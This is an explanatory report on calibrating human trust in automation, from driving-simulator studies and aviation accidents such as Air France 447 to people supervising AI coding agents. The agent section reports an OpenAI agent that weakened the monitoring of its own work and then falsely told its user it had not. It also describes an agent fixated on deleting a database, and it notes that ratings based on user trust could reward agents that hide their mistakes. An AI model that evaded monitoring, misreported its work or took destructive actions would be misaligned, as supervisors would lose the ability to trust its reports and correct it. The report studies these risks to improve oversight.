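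Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the automation's ability never changes. This is a particular problem after a repair. If engineers have found and replaced the part that caused the failure, the failure is little evidence of how the automation will perform now. An operator who knows this could reasonably subtract the 5 that the failure added to β, which would return her trust to 0.90 before she had seen the repaired automation succeed. A major software update could justify lowering her trust, because successes with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

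The model also gives every failure the same weight, so a false alarm counts as much as a miss, and a harmless error as much as a crash. It assumes that people find out immediately whether the automation succeeded, but during routine monitoring they often don't.

### How drivers' trust recovers

In 2019 Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University reported two simulator experiments in which people repeatedly rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The car drove itself on a motorway and overtook other vehicles while the driver played a game on a tablet. In the first experiment, all 31 participants received one takeover request early in the session and another near the end. In between, about half experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

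The second experiment had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Before driving, some participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors and lead to a safe stop. They also experienced one such stop in practice.

| Event | Trust before | Straight after | At the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
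| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Second takeover request | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Malfunction without prior explanation, second experiment | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Malfunction with prior explanation, second experiment | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Trust usually recovered by the next rating, and a malfunction made no significant difference to trust at the end of the main drive. After the second takeover request, however, trust was still falling when the experiment ended. Only one more rating followed that request, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered.

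The prior explanation seems to have prevented the dip without making people trust the car significantly less at the start. However, the groups that experienced the malfunction had only 11 and 12 people, and Kraus and colleagues tested for a dip in each group separately instead of testing whether the dips differed. Participants in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction in practice, but without hearing the reason for it, and their trust still fell by 0.6 when it happened again. This suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice, although the experiments differed in other ways.

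*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019) found that trust recovered less completely. In the study, 122 students took seven short drives in a simulator and completed a trust questionnaire after each one. At the end of the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the car's lane. For one group, the car steered around them; for another, it beeped to request a takeover without giving a reason; for the third, it drove straight on without warning. *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems* (Mishler and Chen, 2020) is a short account of the same study.

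Trust rose over the first three drives. After the fourth, it was significantly lower in the two groups that had needed to step in than in the group that had not. It then rose again, but levelled off below its earlier peak, although the car made no more mistakes. The silent failure did not lower trust significantly more than the takeover request did. This is surprising because only 38 per cent of the drivers who had no warning avoided a crash, compared with 98 per cent of those who received the request.

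The lasting loss of trust may have been warranted rather than undertrust. Mishler asked participants to rate the system as a whole, across all of the drives, and a car that has failed once in seven drives deserves a lower rating than one that has never failed. A crash in a simulator also has no real consequences for the driver, which may be why it did so little extra damage to trust.

Two earlier studies found no loss of trust after takeover requests. Mishler points out that they measured trust only before and after a whole drive with three requests, so they could have missed a temporary dip like the one Kraus and colleagues observed.

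People also differ in how they recover. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed 239 online participants a recording of an automated car driving through ten junctions and asked them to rate their trust after each one. The car usually braked gently, but in most versions it sometimes braked late and hard. Among the 138 people whose data suited the analysis, trust typically dropped sharply after a rough stop and then grew more slowly than it had at the beginning.

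Liu and colleagues divided these people into a "confident" group and a "skeptical" group. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly and had more during the recovery. A fixed period of extra supervision after a failure would therefore end too late for some operators and too early for others. The participants were watching a recording at home, so the study is better evidence about reactions to an uncomfortable ride than to a dangerous failure.

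Trust can also fall when nobody is using the automation. In the simulator experiments in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), trust rose during the session. Four months later it had fallen, but it was still higher than before the experiment. Guo and Yang's model cannot explain a fall without new failures, because its totals never decrease. If forgetting caused the fall, an operator who returns after a long shutdown may need to rebuild some trust even if the automation worked perfectly until the shutdown.

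### Refusing automation that works

A typical trust failure when normal work resumes is to keep rejecting sound automation after a single visible fault. In 1996 Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted the automation preferred to do the work by hand.

Low trust can then keep itself low. Suppose a task has a trust threshold of 0.80, and the failure in the earlier example has reduced the operator's trust to 0.60. She needs to see 15 successes before she will use the automation again, but she won't see any while it is off. Her trust could stay at 0.60 for years, even if the fault was a one-off.

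After a failure, an operator can reassess the automation by letting it run without giving it control. It displays what it would do while she does the work herself, so she can compare its choices with her own. This works well when the right action is clear afterwards, as it usually is when choosing a route for a train, but less well for an emergency function that may not be needed for months.

People can also give back low-risk work first, because it requires less trust, but success at easy work may be weak evidence that the automation can do the task it failed at. For example, if an autopilot has mishandled a landing, taxiing perfectly every day would give the pilot little reason to let it land.

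Operators sometimes accept automation more readily than the 1996 experiment suggests. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates, who used automatic control more than the original operators had. The strongest influence on their overall trust was how dependable they thought the automation was, whereas trust in the original experiment first developed from faith. If the newer result holds more widely, a good record after a repair should restore trust more than reassurance from the manufacturer.

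### Relying on it again too soon

The opposite mistake is to return to full reliance before anyone has fixed the cause. People may be tempted to do this after a few uneventful hours. In the first Ulm experiment, drivers' trust recovered almost at once after a malfunction, even though the car had only become available again and nobody had explained or repaired the fault.

Successful runs are weak evidence that an intermittent fault has gone. Suppose that after a failure there is a 50 per cent chance that the fault is still present, that it makes the automation fail in one run out of 20 while present, and that nothing else causes failures. Fifteen successful runs reduce that chance only to 32 per cent, and it takes 45 to reduce it to 9 per cent. If the fault appears only in fog, any number of successful runs in sunshine will leave the chance at 50 per cent.

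An engineer who finds a broken part can decide much faster whether to trust the automation again. So before returning work to the automation, an operator should ask what caused the failure and what has changed since. If nobody knows, she should keep supervising it closely, especially in the conditions where it failed.

The person who resumes work may not be the one who saw the failure. On 28 October 2018, false readings from a faulty sensor made the automation on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly use the electric trim to push the nose down. The pilots switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. Their log entry mentioned problems with the speed and altitude readings, but not the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the trim. The aircraft went back into service and crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators listed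 the missing information among the contributing factors. Without that information, the second crew trusted the aircraft more than they should have.

### Should the aim be to repair trust?

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after a failure, for example with apologies, explanations or promises. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) cites a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert that found mixed results, with no method clearly the best. Apologies worked better soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe.

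Calibrating trust is a better aim than repairing it, because trust should sometimes stay low after a failure. An apology does not make automation more reliable, so it helps only if the failure has lowered trust too far. If the operator has learned something true about the automation's limits from the failure, an effective apology will make her trust less accurate. An explanation of when the same failure is likely to happen again can help her calibrate her trust.

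John Lee, who co-wrote the 1992 plant study, and Erin Chiou argue that even calibration is too narrow a goal. They think research has concentrated on how automation influences people and neglected how people can influence automation. They want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to the person and the two can resolve conflicts between their goals. After a failure, for instance, a rail signaller might tell a route-setting system to leave one junction alone until further notice, and the system might request confirmation before setting a route nearby.

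This view suits automation that can adapt, because how people work with it partly determines what it can do. The view is less helpful for deciding whether a particular operator trusts a particular system too much. A responsive system could also gain trust by being agreeable while its fault remains. Chiou and Lee base their argument on a review of earlier research and offer it as a guide for future studies, not as a tested method.

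Webb and Hunt propose "satisficing" trust, which means keeping trust good enough for the mission. A team can raise trust, or lower it when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. The team can also give people more control over the robot so that the task requires less trust.

The rule for stepping in shows how that last option works. Suppose taking over from the robot means a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 5 if the robot would have failed. The operator should then let it work alone only if her trust is at least 0.80, so she should not do so if her trust has fallen to 0.60. But if she approves each risky step, a failure might lose only 2 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.50. The robot can then return to work immediately, without an apology or 15 successes, although approving its steps takes some of her time.

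Trust can be high enough for a mission and still be mistaken. If the threshold is 0.80, an operator whose trust is 0.85 will let the robot work alone, even if it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Even with satisficing, therefore, her trust must be calibrated well enough to fall on the same side of the threshold as the robot's actual success rate.

In a 2024 experiment on measuring trust during a mission, Webb and Hunt's research group had 22 people each work with two wheeled robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, and deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant complained that a robot had not come to help and added, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. A robot might one day use such a signal to detect falling trust, but the experiment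 did not test whether adjusting a robot's autonomy in response would make missions more successful.

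## What do these modes look like when people supervise AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, changing files or sending messages. A person gives it a task, such as fixing a fault in a website, and the agent works through many steps to complete it. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where people first used them widely.

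An agent's work divides into versions of the operating modes described earlier.

| Agent work | Closest operating mode | What the person does | Typical trust failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Answering alarms and advice | Permits or rejects every step | Approves a harmful step without reading it |
| Letting it run and interrupting | Routine monitoring | Looks in now and then | Looks too rarely and misses a wrong turn |
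| Being called in | Handover | Answers a question or takes over the work | Assumes that no question means no problem |
| Stopping it | Emergency | Halts the agent and limits the damage | Lets it try once more, or halts a repair that was working |

After stopping an agent, the person also has to decide how much work to give back to it, as she would after any other failure.

A pilot changes operating mode mostly because the flight enters a new phase or something goes wrong. A developer supervising an AI agent can switch with a keystroke from approving every action to letting the agent run, so her trust partly determines which mode she is in. Designers also influence the mode. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting it grow automatically with the agent's capability.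 Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* places most software engineering in the middle of the range, where the developer hands over a bounded task and mostly does not take part, but stays close enough to interrupt.

### Where the parallel with a cockpit holds and where it breaks

A developer who lets an agent run while she answers email is in much the same position as the people in the complacency experiments. If she has to take over, she may know little about what the agent has done.

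Her trust threshold also varies, and it can change even faster than a pilot's because the agent may edit a draft file and make a deletion within the same minute. If reviewing an action means a loss of 1 unit, the threshold is 0.90 for the edit, where a mistake would lose 10 units, but 0.9999 for the deletion, where a mistake would lose 10,000.

The parallel is weaker in other respects. An autopilot has a narrow job, and the crew can see whether it is holding the right altitude. A request to make a website faster has many acceptable results, and the agent may pursue them in ways its supervisor never considered. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, describes an agent that has to upgrade a database and becomes fixated on deleting and recreating it. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability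 incidents are coming* that people can usually predict what their colleagues will do, but that agents will become harder to predict as they become more capable. If he is right, an agent's good record on past tasks will be a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

An agent also usually writes the summary its supervisor reads, whereas a pilot has instruments whose readings do not come from the autopilot.

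Finally, one person may supervise many agents. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes between questions, and each question takes two minutes to understand and answer. One person can then keep at most six agents busy. An employer who counts only finished tasks will be tempted to give her six, but answering their questions would take up all of her time, and she could never check an agent that hadn't asked for help. With three agents, half of her time would be free for checking.

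### What Anthropic's usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how people supervise agents in everyday work. It covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a sample of about a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything.

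| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, took about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that users change strategy with experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users trust the agent more but have not become complacent.

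This is plausible, but the same figures could arise without any improvement in monitoring. A user who approves each action can object when the prompt appears, so she has little reason to interrupt. Experience might change only how often people choose automatic approval. If people interrupt 21 per cent of turns in sessions with automatic approval and 1 per cent in other sessions, and sessions have similar numbers of turns, the overall rate will rise from 5 to 9 per cent as the share of automatic sessions rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Comparing interruption rates within each type of session would show how much of the rise comes from the shift to automatic approval.

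Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would require more human input. They may also not be typical of the people who start using the agent. The figures on automatic approval cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Someone who distrusted the agent would probably have quit long before reaching 750 sessions. The averages could therefore change with experience even if no individual user changed her habits.

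Many interruptions evidently had little to do with catching a dangerous mistake. Claude classified 500,000 of them. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Above all, the data do not show whether users caught the agent's errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns for a new user, who interrupts five times and catches one mistake each time. An experienced user gives it harder work, and it makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns. She interrupts nine times and also catches one each time. She interrupts almost twice as often as the new user but catches a smaller share of the mistakes, 45 per cent instead of 50. Researchers cannot measure how well users monitor an agent without knowing how many mistakes it made.

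Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Anthropic staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the sample from other organisations' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from outside Anthropic, found little supervision in more than 80 per cent of long-running turns. It also found that lightly supervised agents produced the most code during long tasks, but the amount of code does not show how many errors it contains.

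Anthropic believes that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle, which would suggest undertrust. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures task difficulty and the second measures how long the agent ran. METR's estimate is also for a success rate of 50 per cent. At that rate, the rule for stepping in justifies leaving an agent alone only if the burden of stepping in is at least half as great as the loss it would prevent. People who supervised such an agent more closely may therefore have judged it correctly.

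### Approval fatigue

Approving every action works only if people read what they approve. In June 2026 Brandwine told The Register that people "are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). In a passage that Hembree quotes, he said that people who have to approve agents' actions repeatedly start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to monitors that beep for no reason.

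Under Amazon's alternative, "accountability end to end", each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted for a named person, who remains responsible for the result. Narrow permissions and automatic safeguards replace constant approval. Skitka and colleagues found that accountable people made fewer automation errors, which gives this idea some support. But responsibility can improve someone's checking only if she has the time and information to check.

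Brandwine was describing experience rather than an experiment, and Hembree notes that Amazon would profit if customers could run thousands of agents without waiting for people. Amazon also still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. Amazon attributed one of these to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also recommends that a person approve agents' code before it joins the main version of a program. These positions are compatible because reviewing one finished change is a very different job from approving the hundred steps that produced it.

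Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a controlled test of repeated prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The experimenters also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

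| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits Brandwine's account, but fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or they may not have understood the command.

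Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. Together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. People caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5 per cent, which is well below their average catch rate. The commands it missed seem to have been hard for people too, so a tired person's review is a poor backup.

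The test probably exaggerates how careless people are in their own work. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully. Anthropic also doesn't establish that the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The comparison leaves out how often the automated check blocked harmless commands, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. Willison (2026), commenting independently, accepted that fatigue is real but pointed out that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and asked for more outside confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

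In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects exactly the dangerous actions will approve 99.9 per cent. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may often have done so because they preferred another approach, not because the plan was unsafe. Even so, people seem more willing to think about one substantial question than about a stream of small ones.

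Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so the February figures are for an earlier version of the product.

If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The user, who may not have followed the work for an hour, now has to judge individual commands from an agent that has repeatedly tried actions the check flagged as risky. She should read these prompts far more carefully than the ones she used to approve by habit, but they may look much the same.

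Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. People then need less trust in an agent before using it, and the restricted access still protects against serious harm if both the person and the automated check miss a mistake. However, an agent with less access can do less of the work.

### Waiting for the agent to ask

A supervisor can wait for an agent to ask for help instead of watching it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). In 11 per cent, it stopped to ask for approval before acting.

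Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. A supervisor who waits for questions assumes that the agent's silence means the work is going well, but an agent that makes a mistake without any sign of uncertainty will not ask about it. To address this problem, OpenAI has built a separate monitor that reviews a long run as a whole. If the agent seems to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The monitor can catch some silent failures, but if most pauses are false alarms, users will probably learn to press "continue" without checking.

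Software companies are now debating how far to apply this arrangement to outages. Engineers traditionally take turns being on call, so a fault can wake them at night. In a blog post that Hochstein discusses, Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most on-call work. He would have them investigate every alert, fix what they can and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence ready. Tane has founded a company on this idea, though he expects most teams won't adopt it. Google's *AI in SRE* also describes developing autonomous agents for complex on-call duties.

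Agents can start work immediately, and engineers would lose less sleep. If agents also filtered out false alarms, engineers would have more reason to respond quickly to a page.

Hochstein accepts that agents will fix many faults, but he worries that one day an agent will try to repair something it cannot handle and make it worse. People would join only after several failed attempts, and would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising early enough that it needs help, but an agent that misunderstands a fault may also misjudge its ability to fix it.

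Others expect engineers to be less prepared when they are called in, for much the same reasons Bainbridge gave in 1983. InfoQ (2026) and PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, warn that engineers could get out of practice as agents take over the easy cases. Great Circle (2026) adds that engineers who no longer troubleshoot a service may not notice when it behaves oddly.

Both sides could be right. In an invented example, a company has 100 faults a month. Its engineers fix 95 routine ones in 30 minutes each and five hard ones in an hour each, for a total of 52.5 hours of disruption. Agents then take over the routine faults and fix them in five minutes each. The hard ones now take the engineers three hours each, because they are out of practice and have to undo the agents' failed repairs. Total disruption falls to about 23 hours, but the worst outages last three times as long.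 An online shop might welcome that change, but a hospital that depends on its electronic records might not.

The debate still rests mostly on experience and forecasts, but the objections suggest some precautions. A company could limit how many repairs an agent may attempt before it has to page someone, and give engineers one control that withdraws all the agent's permissions. It could also leave some routine faults for people to fix. In the gauge-monitoring experiments, brief returns to manual control improved detection afterwards, though nobody has shown that the same would work for engineers on call.

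A stop control helps only if someone can use it in time. Anthropic reports that its automated check once blocked commands from Claude that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A person watching the screen might have had only seconds to react. As with Auto-GCAS on the F-16, people have to decide beforehand what the agent may do and what will stop it automatically.

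### Trusting an agent's account of its own work

A supervisor who hasn't watched an agent work often learns what it did from the agent's own report. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the monitoring of its work during a coding task and then falsely told the user it hadn't. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not class the incident among its most severe.

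We can't tell from one false denial how often agents misreport their work. But this denial concerned a simple fact about the agent's own actions, and a supervisor might easily have accepted it without checking. Even without knowing why the report was false, she can see that she needs other evidence.

How much an agent's report should raise a supervisor's trust depends on how often she would receive the same report if the work were flawed. Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's finished tasks are sound, and it reports success on every sound one.

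| What the supervisor learns | How often she would learn this if the work were flawed | Chance that the work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success, as it always does | 100% | 90% |
| The agent reports success, but it discloses half of its failures | 50% | 95% |
| A separate test finds no fault | 10% | 99% |

In the top row, she learns nothing from the report, however detailed and confident it is. The separate test is much more informative, as long as the agent cannot change the test or its result. Osmani describes developers increasingly relying on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. If the agent wrote the tests, they may reflect its misunderstanding of the task. The supervisor would then be like the Royal Majesty's officers, who compared the ship's position on a chart with its position on a map when both positions came from the same GPS receiver.

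Software is relatively easy to test, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. People in these fields may have to depend more on the agent's own account of its work, so it matters whether their trust falls when the work gets worse.

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a test system that continually estimates how much a user trusts a chatbot and how much trust the chatbot deserves. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, completing 144 recorded steps. A hidden observer sometimes introduced faults into the chatbot's work. The system estimated a user's trust mostly from whether she accepted each answer, and partly from her ratings.

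After 16 of 25 such drops in quality, the estimate of the user's trust did not change, even though the screen displayed the system's estimate of its own trustworthiness. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. A standard warning to verify the output, when used alone, also left the trust estimate unchanged in 21 of the 26 steps where the system estimated that the user trusted it too much.

These results do not necessarily mean that people were careless. The estimate cannot distinguish a user who missed a fault from one who noticed it and didn't mind, and participants said they tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions. Someone could also have obeyed the warning, checked the answer and found it good enough. The observer chose when to introduce faults and judged how serious they were, so the system's estimate of how much trust it deserved depended partly on the observer's opinion.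 The participants were also reading a chatbot's answers, not supervising an agent that could act.

The chatbot also corrected itself nine times when the observer prompted it. The estimate of the user's trust rose after five of the corrections and fell after three. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw the user had not noticed. If the same is true of agents, users may trust an agent that discloses its mistakes less than one that hides them, and a company that judges its agents by how much users trust them could end up rewarding the agent that hides its mistakes.

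## How can a trust failure be told from other failures?

After an accident, investigators can often establish what a person did with the automation, but they usually have to infer how much she trusted it. A crew that noticed a fault late may have trusted the automation too much, been exhausted, been busy with something more urgent, or had a display that hid the fault. Training people on the automation's limits would not help with the last three problems.

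### A test in three parts

To show that overtrust or undertrust contributed to an accident, an investigator has to answer three questions:

1. What could the automation do in that mode, in the conditions at the time?
2. What did the person rely on it for, or refuse to rely on it for?
3. Would better-calibrated trust have changed what she did in the time available?

Even badly calibrated trust contributed to the accident only if better calibration would have led her to act differently, and soon enough to matter.

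Suppose a pressure alarm sounds in a chemical plant, the operator does nothing to relieve the pressure, and a tank bursts 40 seconds later. The alarm is nearly always right in that day's conditions, so she should have acted on it. The log shows that she silenced it after two seconds and typed "false again", which is good evidence that she trusted it too little. But if the relief valve takes a minute to open, the tank would have burst even if she had believed the alarm, so her undertrust did not contribute to this accident, though it still needs attention before the next alarm.

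Evidence of what the operator expected has to come from something other than the outcome, such as what she said at the time, what she checked, or how she used the automation on other days. Her later account is weaker evidence. In the simulator study described earlier, pilots who had just shut down an engine because of an alert alone insisted that they would never do so.

A person can overtrust automation without being at fault, for example if the manufacturer never told her about the relevant limit.

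### Rival explanations

The plant's log could help identify the cause. If the operator was already working through six other alarms, overload is a better explanation than undertrust. If she was in the eleventh hour of a night shift and had been responding more and more slowly to every alarm, she was probably tired. Distrust of the pressure alarm should mainly affect her response to that alarm.

If the alarm showed only a code shared by several faults, the operator lacked information. If she had to go through three menus to find the pressure reading, the display was poorly designed. If she believed the alarm but opened the wrong valve, she needed more skill or knowledge.

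Several of these causes can be present at once, and some change how much trust a person needs before relying on the automation. For example, a tired pilot may have good reason to leave the landing to the autopilot even though she trusts it no more than when she was rested.

The table gives the typical trust failures in each operating mode, with the traces they leave in logs, recordings and other records.

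| Operating mode | Typical overtrust failure | Trace | Typical undertrust failure | Trace | Likeliest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Checks too rarely | Long gaps between looks, late detection | Checks too often, or does the job by hand | Constant looks, neglected other work | Overload or tired attention |
| Answering alarms and advice | Follows wrong advice, or relies on silence | Acceptance without opening other evidence | Dismisses a correct alarm | Alarm silenced, no action | Did not notice or understand the signal |
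| Handover | Is unprepared to take over | Eyes elsewhere, full hands, late first response | Takes over needlessly, or won't let go | Frequent takeovers with no fault | Short time budget or lack of skill |
| Emergency | Follows a bad instruction | Actions match the instruction despite contrary evidence | Overrides a good instruction | Actions oppose the instruction | Conflicting instructions, or no visible alternative |
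| Return to service after a failure | Relies fully before anyone finds the fault | Automation back on, no repair or test recorded | Keeps rejecting sound automation | Manual control long after the repair | Missing fault report, or orders from a manager |

None of the traces in the table is proof of a trust failure. Late detection shows overtrust only if the person checked less often than she should have, given her other work. Leaving the controls alone is also ambiguous, because the pilots who chose to let Autoland land their aircraft made as few control inputs as unconscious pilots would have.

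### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

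| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2:00 | The captain leaves to rest, and two co-pilots take over |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes control and raises the nose |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| By 2:10:36 | He has asked the pilot flying several times to descend, but the aircraft is still climbing |
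| 2:10:51 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| After 2:12 | The warning repeatedly returns and stops |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

During the cruise, the autopilot could hold the aircraft's height and course only while it had consistent airspeed readings. The crew let it fly while they planned a way through storms. The BEA describes such "confident monitoring" as normal for airline crews. The crew discussed turbulence and whether they could climb, but never the risk of ice crystals blocking the airspeed probes, although pilots had received information about earlier incidents. The crew may therefore have trusted the airspeed readings too much.

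However, the kind of complacency seen in the monitoring experiments cannot explain the accident, because nobody was slow to notice the failure. The readings went wrong only a second or two before the autopilot disconnected with a loud warning, and the pilot took control at once.

He then raised the nose far too sharply. In a simulation without his inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled left, but its pitch and height changed little. The BEA attributes his first reaction to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It is less sure why he kept climbing. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. Neither reason involves trust in automation, so the first few seconds look more like a failure of skill under surprise.

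The co-pilots soon recognised that the airspeed readings were wrong, but they did not use the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which requires a pilot to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. The aircraft's computers had detected the inconsistent speeds, but they showed the crew only a changing list of the consequences. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. Missing information and overload explain this part of the accident better than trust does.

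By about 2:11:06, all three airspeed displays were working again and showed 185 knots, 90 knots less than before the autopilot disconnected. About half a minute later, the pilot flying said he had the impression that they "have speed", and reduced the thrust to idle. He may have disregarded the readings because they had just been wrong, though no recording shows whether he looked at them. If he did disregard them for that reason, his distrust was correct at 2:10:16 but was undertrust less than a minute later.

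### The stall warning

The stall warning that began at 2:10:51 was correct, but the pilot flying did not lower the nose. Undertrust is one possible reason. The warning's two short bursts after the autopilot disconnected could easily have seemed false, and many crews in similar incidents thought the stall warning did not fit the situation.

He may also have trusted the flight director too much. It displays bars that show a pilot how to move the aircraft to follow a selected path. The bars had disappeared and then come back four seconds before the warning, and they now indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks they probably influenced him.

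Another possibility is mode confusion, in which the pilot flying thought the aircraft could not stall. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a stall, but they had switched to a mode without this protection. The other co-pilot had read out the change, but the pilot flying may not have taken it in.

Two explanations do not involve trust. The pilot may not have registered the warning, since neither co-pilot mentioned it in 54 seconds. The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear when the two conflict. Alternatively, he may have believed the warning and responded wrongly. Full thrust and a pitch of about 12.5 degrees were part of the stall-warning procedure for take-off, and he may have remembered these settings without realising that they would not work at 37,000 feet.

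An earlier flight suggests how much the response to the stall warning mattered. In 2003, ice blocked at least two of the probes on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots raised the nose when the autopilot disconnected, and one pulled the stick back as far as it would go. But they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their height varied by less than 600 feet. The Air France crew might have recovered if they had done the same within the first few seconds. However, a single comparison cannot show why the two crews responded differently, and the BEA had no report from the TAM crew.

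The warning later stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right thing to do, made the measurements valid and brought the warning back, while raising the nose could silence it again. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have responded to the returning warning by raising the nose.

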